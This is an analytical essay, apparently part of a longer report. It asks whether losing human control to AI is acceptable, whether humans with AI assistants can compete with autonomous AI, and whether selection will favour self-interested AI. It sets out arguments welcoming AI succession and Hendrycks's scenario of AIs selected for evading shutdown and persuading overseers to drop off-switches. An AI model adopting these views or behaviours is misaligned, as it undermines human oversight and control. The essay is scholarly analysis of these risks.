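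Solving alignment would make Barnett's peaceful outcome more likely, because a developer could build systems that had their own aims but firmly respected people's rights and property. However, every powerful system would have to respect those rights, and so would every successor those systems built. If some did not, people would have to rely on the others to defend them.

### Successors to be proud of

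In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can impose a common plan. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

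Patel accepted every step, but the last one seems doubtful if alignment is solved. A loyal AI could be far smarter than its owner and still leave her in charge, which strategy-stealing requires. The lack of a common plan may also be temporary, since one government or company could get far enough ahead to impose its own. If enhanced humans took over, Sutton's prediction would come true, but many people would say humans had kept control.

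Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and could go well or badly, but his reasons for welcoming it don't depend on its inevitability. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would count building one as a triumph of science and the humanities. He also sees AI as the latest of four great stages in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, and parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. People would understand the minds they designed, so they could improve them deliberately, and those minds could go on to design others. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see these minds as offspring or as strangers.

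Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, because Nazis were human and nobody should happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor and that most people already have no influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He thinks people should concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can control much better, and not feel entitled to decide how the universe turns out.

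Patel then suggested raising AI as good parents raise children. Such parents don't plan for their son to become president, but they try to make him honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, but he accepted that people could teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

That condition is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for succession. Byrnes points out that most living people presumably don't want anyone to create a new intelligent species that takes over, and they would have no say in it. Most American adults in the 2023 survey wanted to ban sentient AI. Sutton is right that most people have little influence now, but they can sometimes replace the humans who have more, whereas a complete succession would leave no humans in power to replace.

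According to Byrnes, both Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another prominent AI researcher, expect AI to become a successor species and think this is fine, so they do little to steer the transition beyond trying to bring it about quickly. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a report that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. That accusation is fair only if digital lives would matter morally, which depends on what those lives would be like.

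### Descendants with different values

Hanson says that AI systems will be our descendants. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. By this definition, most human genes have been cultural rather than biological for at least ten thousand years. AI systems are now inheriting human habits such as laughter, friendship, music and law, and will tend to pass them on to the systems they help to build. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means "descendants" literally, because evolution through DNA is just one case of a more general theory.

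He thinks evolution makes creatures wary of rivals that live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very strange ones, and that people who fear AI are treating their own descendants as rivals. He compares them to someone who wants to stop anybody from leaving Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber people on Earth and might attack them. Nobody lives in space yet, so there is no rival group to fear, only descendants who might live there.

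Hanson made an earlier version of this argument in his 2012 reply to *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He argued that humanity's power has grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. Because people live at least as long as they used to, they increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and want different things. When Hanson took one of the chapter's warnings about AI and replaced the words for machines with "descendants", it still made sense as a warning about one's grandchildren.

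Some historical evidence supports him. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, argue that competition has shaped the past much more than anyone's deliberate choices. Farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers because farming fed more people. Japan's rulers largely did without firearms for over 200 years, which suited a samurai-dominated society, but after 1853 the threat of Western colonisation forced them to take up guns again and adopt many Western customs.

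But natural selection is a poor moral guide. It also favours the cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and people who use contraception act against it without making a mistake. The person who republished Hanson's 2012 reply objected that someone could also call a computer virus our descendant, but nobody would conclude that we should indulge it. A commenter added that generations have disagreed about which god to worship or which enemies to kill, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers.

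In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson asks how sure people are that humans would be less likely than AI to kill earlier generations if culture changed much faster. This is a good challenge to anyone who assumes human descendants would be safer, because nobody can be sure. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith discusses Hanson's critique and grants for the sake of argument that, even without AI, human values would eventually drift until the future was worthless by our standards. He thinks that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to seek more control over it, not less.

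Solving alignment would also weaken the comparison with earlier generations. Hanson observes that parents have had only modest success in passing on their values. A developer who could reliably choose an AI's aims could do much better than any parent has, so parents' failures are weak evidence of whether the developer would fail. Clarke and Whittlestone think advanced AI could increase humanity's ability to shape the future, partly by helping people cooperate instead of wasting resources on conflict.

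Hanson would reply that this sounds like brainwashing. He thinks people are rightly revolted by the idea of children so committed to what they were taught that they can't question it. But a developer has to give an AI some aims, and the person who republished his reply pointed out that building an unfriendly AI imposes values on it just as much as building a friendly one. A developer could also follow Patel's suggestion and build an AI that is honest and gentle but still able to argue with its makers.

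### Relying on the successors' values

Byrnes's other main objection is that AI's values would become a single point of failure. When humans run the world badly, other humans can vote them out, refuse to obey them or wait for them to die. If autonomous AI runs it, the future depends on the AI having good values and keeping them. Even if solving alignment gave it good values at the start, it might reject them after thinking about them, lose them by altering itself, or design successors that don't share them.

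Dividing power among many AI systems would make a single mistake less dangerous, because systems with good values could restrain one with bad values. This helps if their mistakes are independent, but systems that came from a few companies and learned in similar ways might all go wrong together. The systems would also have to compete with one another, and competition could change them even if they all started with good values.

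A developer who wanted to follow Sutton's advice responsibly could try to build successors with the nobler human social instincts that would lead Byrnes to trust them, but others might build successors without those instincts.

### What a fully competitive world would contain

Bostrom imagines a civilisation with nobody left to experience what it achieves, which he calls a Disneyland with no children. Such a civilisation would have lost something more basic than human control. It could look fine from outside, and it could arise without AI systems ever harming anyone on purpose. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Sutton, judges succession partly by what the successors will achieve.

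Carlsmith compares consciousness to holiday time to explain how competition could produce such a world. A demanding employer gives workers only as much holiday as keeps them productive. If an unconscious system could do the same work as a conscious one using slightly less energy, employers who didn't care about consciousness would choose the unconscious one.

Barnett expects advanced AI to be conscious. Consciousness seems to be widespread among animals, so it probably does something useful, and the perception and long-term planning that an agent needs may be enough to produce it. Byrnes also strongly expects powerful AI to be conscious, though he calls this opinion controversial. They may be right, but the evidence from animals shows only that consciousness is one way to produce intelligent behaviour, and AI might produce it without being conscious.

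Carlsmith considers a world in which competition constantly favours agents that value power and growth for their own sake. It would still contain intelligent minds, because the competitors would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. He is much less sure that it would contain the other things people value.

| What people value | Why it might survive | Why it might disappear |
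|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Any agent that models itself and the world may have it | Unconscious agents may do the same work more cheaply |
| Pleasure | It may come with getting what one wants | An agent may pursue its aims without enjoying anything |
| Beauty | Things that work well can be beautiful, as a gazelle is | Missiles and factories also work well |
| Love and cooperation | Being kind to useful partners may pay | Being kind to the weak may not |
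| Variety | Rivals may keep finding new ways to live, as in an ecosystem | Every competitor may end up using the same strategy |

Carlsmith thinks consciousness has a reasonable chance of surviving, because it may be a basic feature of any mind that can reflect on itself. He is more doubtful about pleasure, and about kindness towards anyone who has nothing to offer. He worries more generally that when competition strongly favours only one of two things that usually go together, the other can be lost. For example, growers who bred tomatoes to survive long journeys ended up with tomatoes that had little flavour.

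After a talk Carlsmith gave on this subject, an audience member suggested that competition might reward goodness, as markets reward firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. If one unconscious AI wanted staples and another wanted paperclips, they could both gain from trade and build many factories, and by market standards this would be a success. Someone who cares only about satisfying preferences, no matter whose, might agree. But people who care about conscious beings would need some of the wealth to belong to those beings, or at least to agents that cared about them.

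Another audience member asked whether such a world might contain valuable things that humans haven't thought of. Carlsmith agreed that it might, but thought any specific good thing was unlikely to appear by accident.

Clarke and Whittlestone add a reason to think that competition among digital minds could be worse than anything in human history. Biological people need some minimum of wellbeing to survive and keep competing, which limits how bad competition can make their lives. Employers have to let workers sleep, for example, because people who never sleep soon can't work. Digital people, meaning conscious simulations of people, might have no such needs. Even if competition were no fiercer than it is now, they could come under pressure to edit their own preferences, and their lives could become much emptier. A woman who missed her friends might delete the wish to see them because seeing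 them took two hours a day.

The minimum level of wellbeing that biology sets has never been very high, since slaves and factory-farmed animals have survived in terrible conditions. Removing that minimum could also help in some ways. A digital worker might edit out her exhaustion and misery, and she would remain competitive if she worked just as well without them. But if misery made workers slightly more productive, competition would favor keeping it. People would have to protect the wellbeing of digital minds deliberately, because biology would no longer provide any protection.

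Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether a world of unrestrained competition would be a mix of good and bad, like nature, or would contain nothing of value, or a great deal of suffering. He concludes that people should not simply accept completely unrestrained competition, because it could plausibly lead to a really bad world. Even someone who was 70% confident that consciousness comes with intelligence would be accepting a 30% chance that a civilisation of brilliant machines would contain no conscious beings. This is a good argument for caution about unrestrained competition, but it doesn't apply to every future in which humans lack control, because a few kind AI systems that limited competition might protect consciousness better than humans who didn't.

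### Whether prevention would be worse

Even someone who expects a bad outcome might think that preventing it would be worse. In his 2012 reply, Hanson calls people who want to control the values of all future minds "value totalitarians", comparing them to political totalitarians, who sacrifice economic growth to keep control of society. They would need every team that builds AI to agree on the same values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power that trying would require. He still concedes that the approach deserves a place among the possible responses.

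Sutton objects more broadly to controlling AI out of fear. In his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he calls for decentralised cooperation, which BetaKit describes as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. According to NUS News, he thinks many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control. He thinks such control would stifle cooperation, which he regards as the source of everything good in the world.

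But accepting succession could also centralise power. If the most intelligent beings gain resources and power, as Sutton expects, one of them may gain nearly all of both. People who refused to restrain AI because they feared a tyrant could then end up with one anyway. Cooperation between beings with different goals also usually requires somebody to stop those who would rather steal than trade.

Carlsmith takes the dangers of control as seriously as Hanson does. He compares restraining new kinds of agent to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He worries about totalitarian government, monopolies that crush newcomers, and a world that stops learning. He also warns that people who support stronger control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable restraint,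 at least on agents with power-maximising values.

He and Hanson disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson mainly objects to controlling everything that affects values. A ban on a few extreme aims would leave our descendants free to reject our politics, religion and tastes. But even a narrow ban would require someone to check AI systems for the forbidden aims, and a government that could do that could also check them for loyalty to its opponents.

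## Whether people with AI assistants can keep pace with AI acting alone

Nobody would need to restrain AI that acts alone if people with AI assistants could keep up with it. Premise 3 of the argument for losing control is that they couldn't. The two sides disagree about whether a person who chooses the direction and checks the results adds enough to make up for the time she takes, and whether she still will when AI is much better than it is now.

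### The argument from unpredictability

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people with AI could keep pace with AI acting alone. An AI with a short-term goal, in their sense, makes something that people can judge on its merits, such as a computer program or a bridge design. An AI with a long-term goal pursues a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence before trying it, such as making a country richer over a generation. Barak and Edelman think humans would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were far more powerful than AI without them in several important fields, and could beat people assisted by short-term AI.

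Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both firms benefit from AI's skill at engineering, so the all-AI firm's only extra advantage is its chief executive. They think this advantage would be small, because companies and countries, a bit like the weather, are hard to predict far ahead. Better computers have greatly improved forecasts for the next few days, but for a particular day next year nobody can do better than the seasonal average. Past some point, a brilliant strategist may likewise predict no better than a sensible person with a few rules of thumb.

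They also expected long-term AI to be hard to train. If every step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 100 steps works 37% of the time, but a plan of 1,000 steps almost never does. A system that learned only from final results would have hardly any successes to learn from. Developers have since made a lot of progress on longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and its best model two years later could complete 12-hour tasks, which are still far shorter than a ten-year business plan.

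Barak and Edelman support their argument with army test scores for Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 1.2 above but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly.

This is weak evidence, because boards look for several qualities at once, which lowers chief executives' average score on each. If success depended equally on four unrelated qualities, and boards always chose from the top 0.1% overall, chief executives would average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on any one of them. We can also infer little from the scores about a mind far outside the human range.

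### Small advantages that add up

One critic objected that the weather is a poor comparison because it always stays within certain limits, so early differences eventually stop mattering. Wealth and technology accumulate, the critic argued, and humanity is nowhere near the limit of either.

An AI could benefit from this without seeing far into the future. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even bet can't predict any of them, but after 10,000 bets she has about a 98% chance of being ahead. A company could similarly pull ahead by making slightly better decisions about prices, staff and research every week.

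Barak replied that over long periods a simple trend matters most and the rest is noise, so complicated strategies gain little. The betting example suggests this reply is incomplete, because a small, steady advantage can produce a different trend. But the human-led firm wouldn't necessarily lose, because its chief executive could also leave the weekly decisions to AI. She would fall behind only on decisions that she insisted on making herself or that had to wait for her.

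Other readers doubted that this arrangement would last. One suspected that the AI adviser would easily end up in charge, with the person playing only a minor part. Another pointed out that if AI with long-term goals had even a mild advantage, equivalent to 50% more computing power, almost everyone might choose to use it. A modest gap in growth matters a great deal if it persists, as the example of the two firms showed.

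Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Similarly, a chief executive might understand an AI's plan even if she could never have devised it. Checking works best when the AI can explain its reasoning in steps, and less well when the plan depends on an intuition about markets that the AI learned from millions of examples.

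Human-led firms might also win trust more easily. One reader argued that people would rather deal with a human-led firm than an all-AI firm of similar ability, because it would seem less dangerous. That could matter a lot, since gaining power usually requires allies, lenders and customers. Barak added that people distrust leaders who aren't like them, so an AI would have to be far better than a human before anybody put it in charge.

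This advantage may not survive close competition. A critic pointed out that an AI could hire a human to act as its public face, and that it would easily find people willing to do it. Solving alignment could also reduce the advantage, because a firm that could prove its AI was honest might seem more trustworthy than one with an ordinary human in charge. Customers who say they prefer human-led firms may still buy from whichever firm is cheapest.

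### Chess players and experimental subjects

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Barak and Edelman note that human-computer teams consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major tournament for such teams since 2017, when the program AlphaZero taught itself chess, presumably because the human would now be unnecessary.

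Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so better calculation keeps helping for longer than it might in business. Barak and Edelman can therefore accept the chess result without giving up their argument. But the result still shows that people can contribute meaningfully for years and then no longer do so.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to make results worse when the AI was better. Teams also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions.

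A person who is free to accept an AI's good advice can still make the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person overrules ten of them. If the AI was wrong in four of those ten cases, she corrects four mistakes and introduces six, so the team gets 88 right. If it was wrong in six of them, the team gets 92 right. She helps only if she can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, and this gets harder as its mistakes become rarer.

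Most of these experiments involved short tasks and AI systems from before mid-2023. Many also required a person to make every final decision, whereas a sensible firm would let AI make the decisions it handled better. So the experiments are good evidence against having a person make every decision, but they provide little evidence about a chief executive who makes only a few large ones.

### A company that doubled its output

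Programming provides the best evidence of what happens to human review when AI does most of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double code changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

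| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer was handling more changes on average, but people were reviewing a smaller share of the total.

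AI probably caused much of the rise in output, though not all of it. The estimate from He and colleagues is a gain of about 46%, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to the best case than to the average.

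Less human review caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that people skipped may have added little, or AI review may have been a good substitute. But these measures would miss slower damage, such as code becoming impossible to understand.

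Other evidence also indicates that review takes substantial time and effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but they found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval. At Anthropic, human review has become the main constraint on producing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

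Using AI to help review code may not solve the problem. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who did so had no less difficulty keeping up, although this may be because the most overloaded teams are the quickest to adopt it. At least one company, StrongDM, has given up on human review altogether and instructs its AI agents that people must not review their code.

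These companies' experience shows that human review can become a bottleneck within a year, and that a company under pressure to produce more will skip some of that review. Their AI still works for them, though, so this doesn't show AI with its own aims winning a competition.

### What people still add

Research is a better test than programming of whether AI can choose a direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days to work, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

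The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans helped only with practical problems, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

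An experienced supervisor could probably have corrected some of these mistakes in a short conversation, which makes the study the best evidence here that human judgement still adds value. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't give a person with AI assistants the same six days, so nobody knows how much better a team would have done. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, but the study covered only two questions, and its results may not apply to later models.

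AI does much better when a problem comes with a clear measure of success. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

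This contrast fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be most useful for work that people can judge on its merits. It gives less support to their explanation, which is that the distant future is unpredictable. The agents in the NeurIPS study failed because they gave up on good ideas too early, and better training might fix that.

OpenAI's own figures also suggest that people still contribute. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research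 questions with less human supervision.

The intervention figure shows that people were still involved, but not how much they helped. A person may step in when the agent would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with unclear outcomes.

Anthropic has tried to compare human and AI judgement directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked poor human choices, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, because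 they were all tested on the same moments.

Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research that Claude "leads" also suggests that the human role is shrinking, although Anthropic was rating its own work. Its customers may be delegating more slowly. Anthropic reports that in November 2025 people worked with Claude in 52% of conversations on its website and handed the task over in 45%, a shift back towards working together. Changes to the product may explain some of that shift.

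### When good advice arrives too late

Human review can make a firm less competitive even if it is as useful as ever, because it holds up more work when the AI is faster. Suppose an AI project has a 40% chance of success, and eight hours of human review raises this to 60%. One AI works continuously, and one person reviews its projects. Each project takes the AI 40 hours, 4 hours or 24 minutes, depending on its speed. The number of successes in 1,000 hours would be as follows.

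| | 40 hours per project | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The AI waits for every review | 12.5 | 50 | 71 |
| The AI carries on, and the person reviews what she can | 15 | 125 | 1,025 |
| Share of projects reviewed if the AI carries on | 100% | 50% | 5% |

If the AI has to wait for a person to review its work, review helps when projects are slow but is a serious handicap when they are fast. If the AI can start another project while it waits, review never makes the results worse, but the person reviews a smaller share of them as projects get faster. The increase in successes from her review falls from 50% to 2.5%. The software company was moving in the same direction when it let people do a smaller share of the reviewing.

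The example treats every project as equally important. If a few decisions matter far more than the rest, a person could review those and leave the others to AI. This is roughly what Barak and Edelman's human chief executive does, and it fits the earlier finding that programmers reject many more of an AI's plans than of its individual actions. This works as long as the person can recognise the important decisions and there are few enough to examine. In a war or a fast-moving market, there might be too many.

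### A trial over longer tasks

A trial could test Barak and Edelman's argument by giving the same projects to three kinds of team. In the first, AI would work alone; in the second, a person would approve a few main decisions; and in the third, a person would direct AI assistants throughout. Every team would have the same budget and deadline, and the researchers would assign projects at random. Some projects would last a day and others several months, such as running a small business or developing a product. The judges wouldn't know which team had done the work.

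Barak and Edelman would expect any advantage of AI working alone to shrink as projects got longer. Their critics would expect it to last or grow, because small gains accumulate. One critic predicted more specifically that extra intelligence helps most over intermediate periods, when the future is hard to predict but not yet impossible. Researchers would need to test projects of several lengths to distinguish this pattern from a steady decline in the advantage.

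The trial would need nearly 400 projects in each group to detect a difference between a 40% and a 50% success rate with reasonable confidence. Researchers would also have to repeat it as AI improved, because the results of a trial of chess teams in 2005 would no longer have held in 2020.

AI companies could start with an easier test: in a random half of low-risk research tasks, they could stop people from intervening until the agent had finished. This would show how many interventions had been necessary. Outsiders can't easily run this test. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to publish. Even a perfect test would cover tasks lasting hours or days, but Barak and Edelman's case for a human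 chief executive is about decisions whose results take years to appear.

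## Whether selection or design decides what AI systems want

If alignment is solved, developers can decide what each AI system wants when they build it. They have much less say over which systems become common, because that depends on which ones people buy, copy and keep running. If one design spreads faster than the rest, its aims will eventually be typical of AI, even if most developers would have chosen different ones. This process is called selection, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

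### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on some of their features, and those features must affect how much the individuals spread. These conditions don't require DNA, and Darwin applied natural selection to languages.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that AI systems increasingly meet these conditions. Training produces different models, and users adapt them further. People copy successful models or train new ones to imitate them. The models compete for computing power, money and attention, and some get far more of these than others.

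That is enough for some selection to occur, but cars and dog breeds meet the conditions too. We can't infer from these conditions what selection will favour, or how much it will matter compared with deliberate design.

### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI that pursues its own interests with little regard for people. He illustrates this with a story in which companies check their AI systems carefully at first, then stop after finding no mistakes for months. They give the systems vague goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire.

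If some companies tell their AI never to break the law and others tell it only not to get caught, the AI with the looser rule has more options and does better whenever breaking the law would pay. Less successful companies then copy the looser rule. Systems that are good at gaining influence and avoiding shutdown also tend to last longer, so those traits spread too. Hendrycks thinks this could happen even if some developers built altruistic AI, because less altruistic systems would outcompete it, so solving alignment wouldn't resolve his concern.

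He also expects AI to evolve through perhaps millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. That might be true of small changes to software, but training a new leading model takes much longer. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that it takes three months to a year. That gives AI 25 to 120 generations for each human one, which is still a large advantage but leaves people time to notice what is happening.

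The lawbreaking example does not fully support Hendrycks's argument, because an AI that breaks the law to make money for its owner may still be perfectly obedient. If owners can choose their systems' aims, competition between them could make unscrupulous AIs common without producing any that work for themselves. Competition would produce self-interested AIs only if a system's success depended on what it did for itself, such as persuading its overseers that an off-switch was a needless risk. An owner who noticed this would have good reason to replace the system.

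### Breeding AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote the main reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They point out that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that a population can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian populations, offspring differ slightly from their parents and nobody plans the differences. AI engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, so they can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for a lucky accident. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so AI has no neat family tree and natural selection has less influence on it.

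Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Boudry's talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* (Foresight Institute) uses the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. Farmers can compete fiercely while their sheep stay gentle, because farmers choose to breed from the gentle ones. Companies that want helpful AI might similarly favour helpfulness however hard they compete.

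The domestication analogy is a strong reply while people control which AI systems get copied, and solving alignment would make people far better breeders. But it doesn't guarantee they will breed for gentleness. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might want an AI that is aggressive and hard to stop. Domestication gives AI the traits its breeders want, which may not be the traits everyone else wants.

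Another reason for optimism is that computers can copy a goal without error. Boudry and Friederich note that copying DNA introduces about one mistake in every 100,000 letters, though cells then repair most of these mistakes. Digital copying can be much more accurate, and evolution needs variation, so it isn't obvious where mutations in AI would come from. They might be copying errors, or designers might introduce them on purpose.

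Exact copying would preserve the goals of each line of AI systems, but not the mix of goals in the population. Suppose 1% of AI systems have goals that nobody else wants, and these systems spread 10% faster per generation than the rest. After 49 generations they will be the majority, even if no system's goals ever change. New variants can also arise without copying errors, when somebody retrains a model or an AI designs a different successor.

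Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if very capable AI "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, natural selection could favour the systems best at staying alive and eliminating rivals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. It similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what to select for, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. The three warn that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks we are further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

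The argument from evolution mostly describes what could happen after people release AI that nobody controls, and gives them no new reason to release it. But even without such a release, people could gradually stop choosing which AI systems get copied, if companies let their AI systems decide which other AI systems to buy and copy.

### When AI designs its successors

AI systems have begun to help design themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results, and keep the successful changes for later generations. People set up the process, but they don't choose each change.

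Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a world in which each program designs its own successors and people decide how much computing power each program gets. That amount is the program's fitness. Harris proves that fitness needn't rise over time, because each program could design a slightly less fit successor forever.

A program's long-run success depends more on its descendants than on the program itself. Suppose one program doubles in its first generation, but its successors only hold steady. Another holds steady in its first generation, but its successors grow by 50% per generation. A buyer who looked only at the first generation would choose the first program, but after ten generations its line is only twice its original size, while the second line has grown to 38 times its original size.

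Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of "locked" copies of itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness that any reachable design can have. Exact copying, which seemed to protect against evolution, therefore helps the fastest-spreading design take over, because its successors keep whatever made it successful.

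This needn't be bad for people, since in the model they decide what counts as success and could give computing power only to systems that serve them well. But Harris, Lo and Zhao all warn that if people evaluate AI imperfectly, selection can favour systems that do well in the evaluation over systems that do what people want. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adapt to what people do.

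Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation compares the speeds of three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, each system's behaviour is fixed and better-adapted systems become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if those systems start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, systems also learn and pass on what they have learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each system also generates several variants of itself, tests them, and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution, and agent-directed evolution is the fastest.

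At that point, design and selection would no longer be alternatives, because AI systems would both design the variants and choose between them. With alignment solved, each system could try to give its successors the aims its owner chose, but people would have less and less time to notice any failure.

### How selection could favour helping people

Selection might also benefit people. Butler thought machines would treat humans kindly because they depended on them, and Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution examines when natural selection would favour such kindness. An AI that needs people doesn't automatically gain anything by helping them. If one line of AI systems maintains the electricity grid, its competitors can use the electricity without doing any maintenance.

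The model follows lineages, which are groups of AI systems that share an inherited policy, such as all the copies of one AI model. Each copy either helps people, which slows its own growth, or is "self-directed" and uses all its resources to make more copies. A lineage is defined by the probability f that a copy will help. Lo and Zhao call helping "alignment", so their term describes whether a system's behaviour benefits people, not what the system is trying to do.

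In this model, helping people can benefit a lineage of AI systems because it works as insurance. Copies of one AI model share weights and often data centres, so a single fault can hit all of them at once. OpenAI, for example, reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. After a serious failure, many systems would need people to repair or restart them, or to pay for new hardware. If people prioritise the copies that have helped them, a lineage that has given some help will recover better.

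Growth compounds, so over a long period the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth outgrows the others, even if another has higher average growth. Investors who follow the Kelly rule outperform others in the long run for the same reason.

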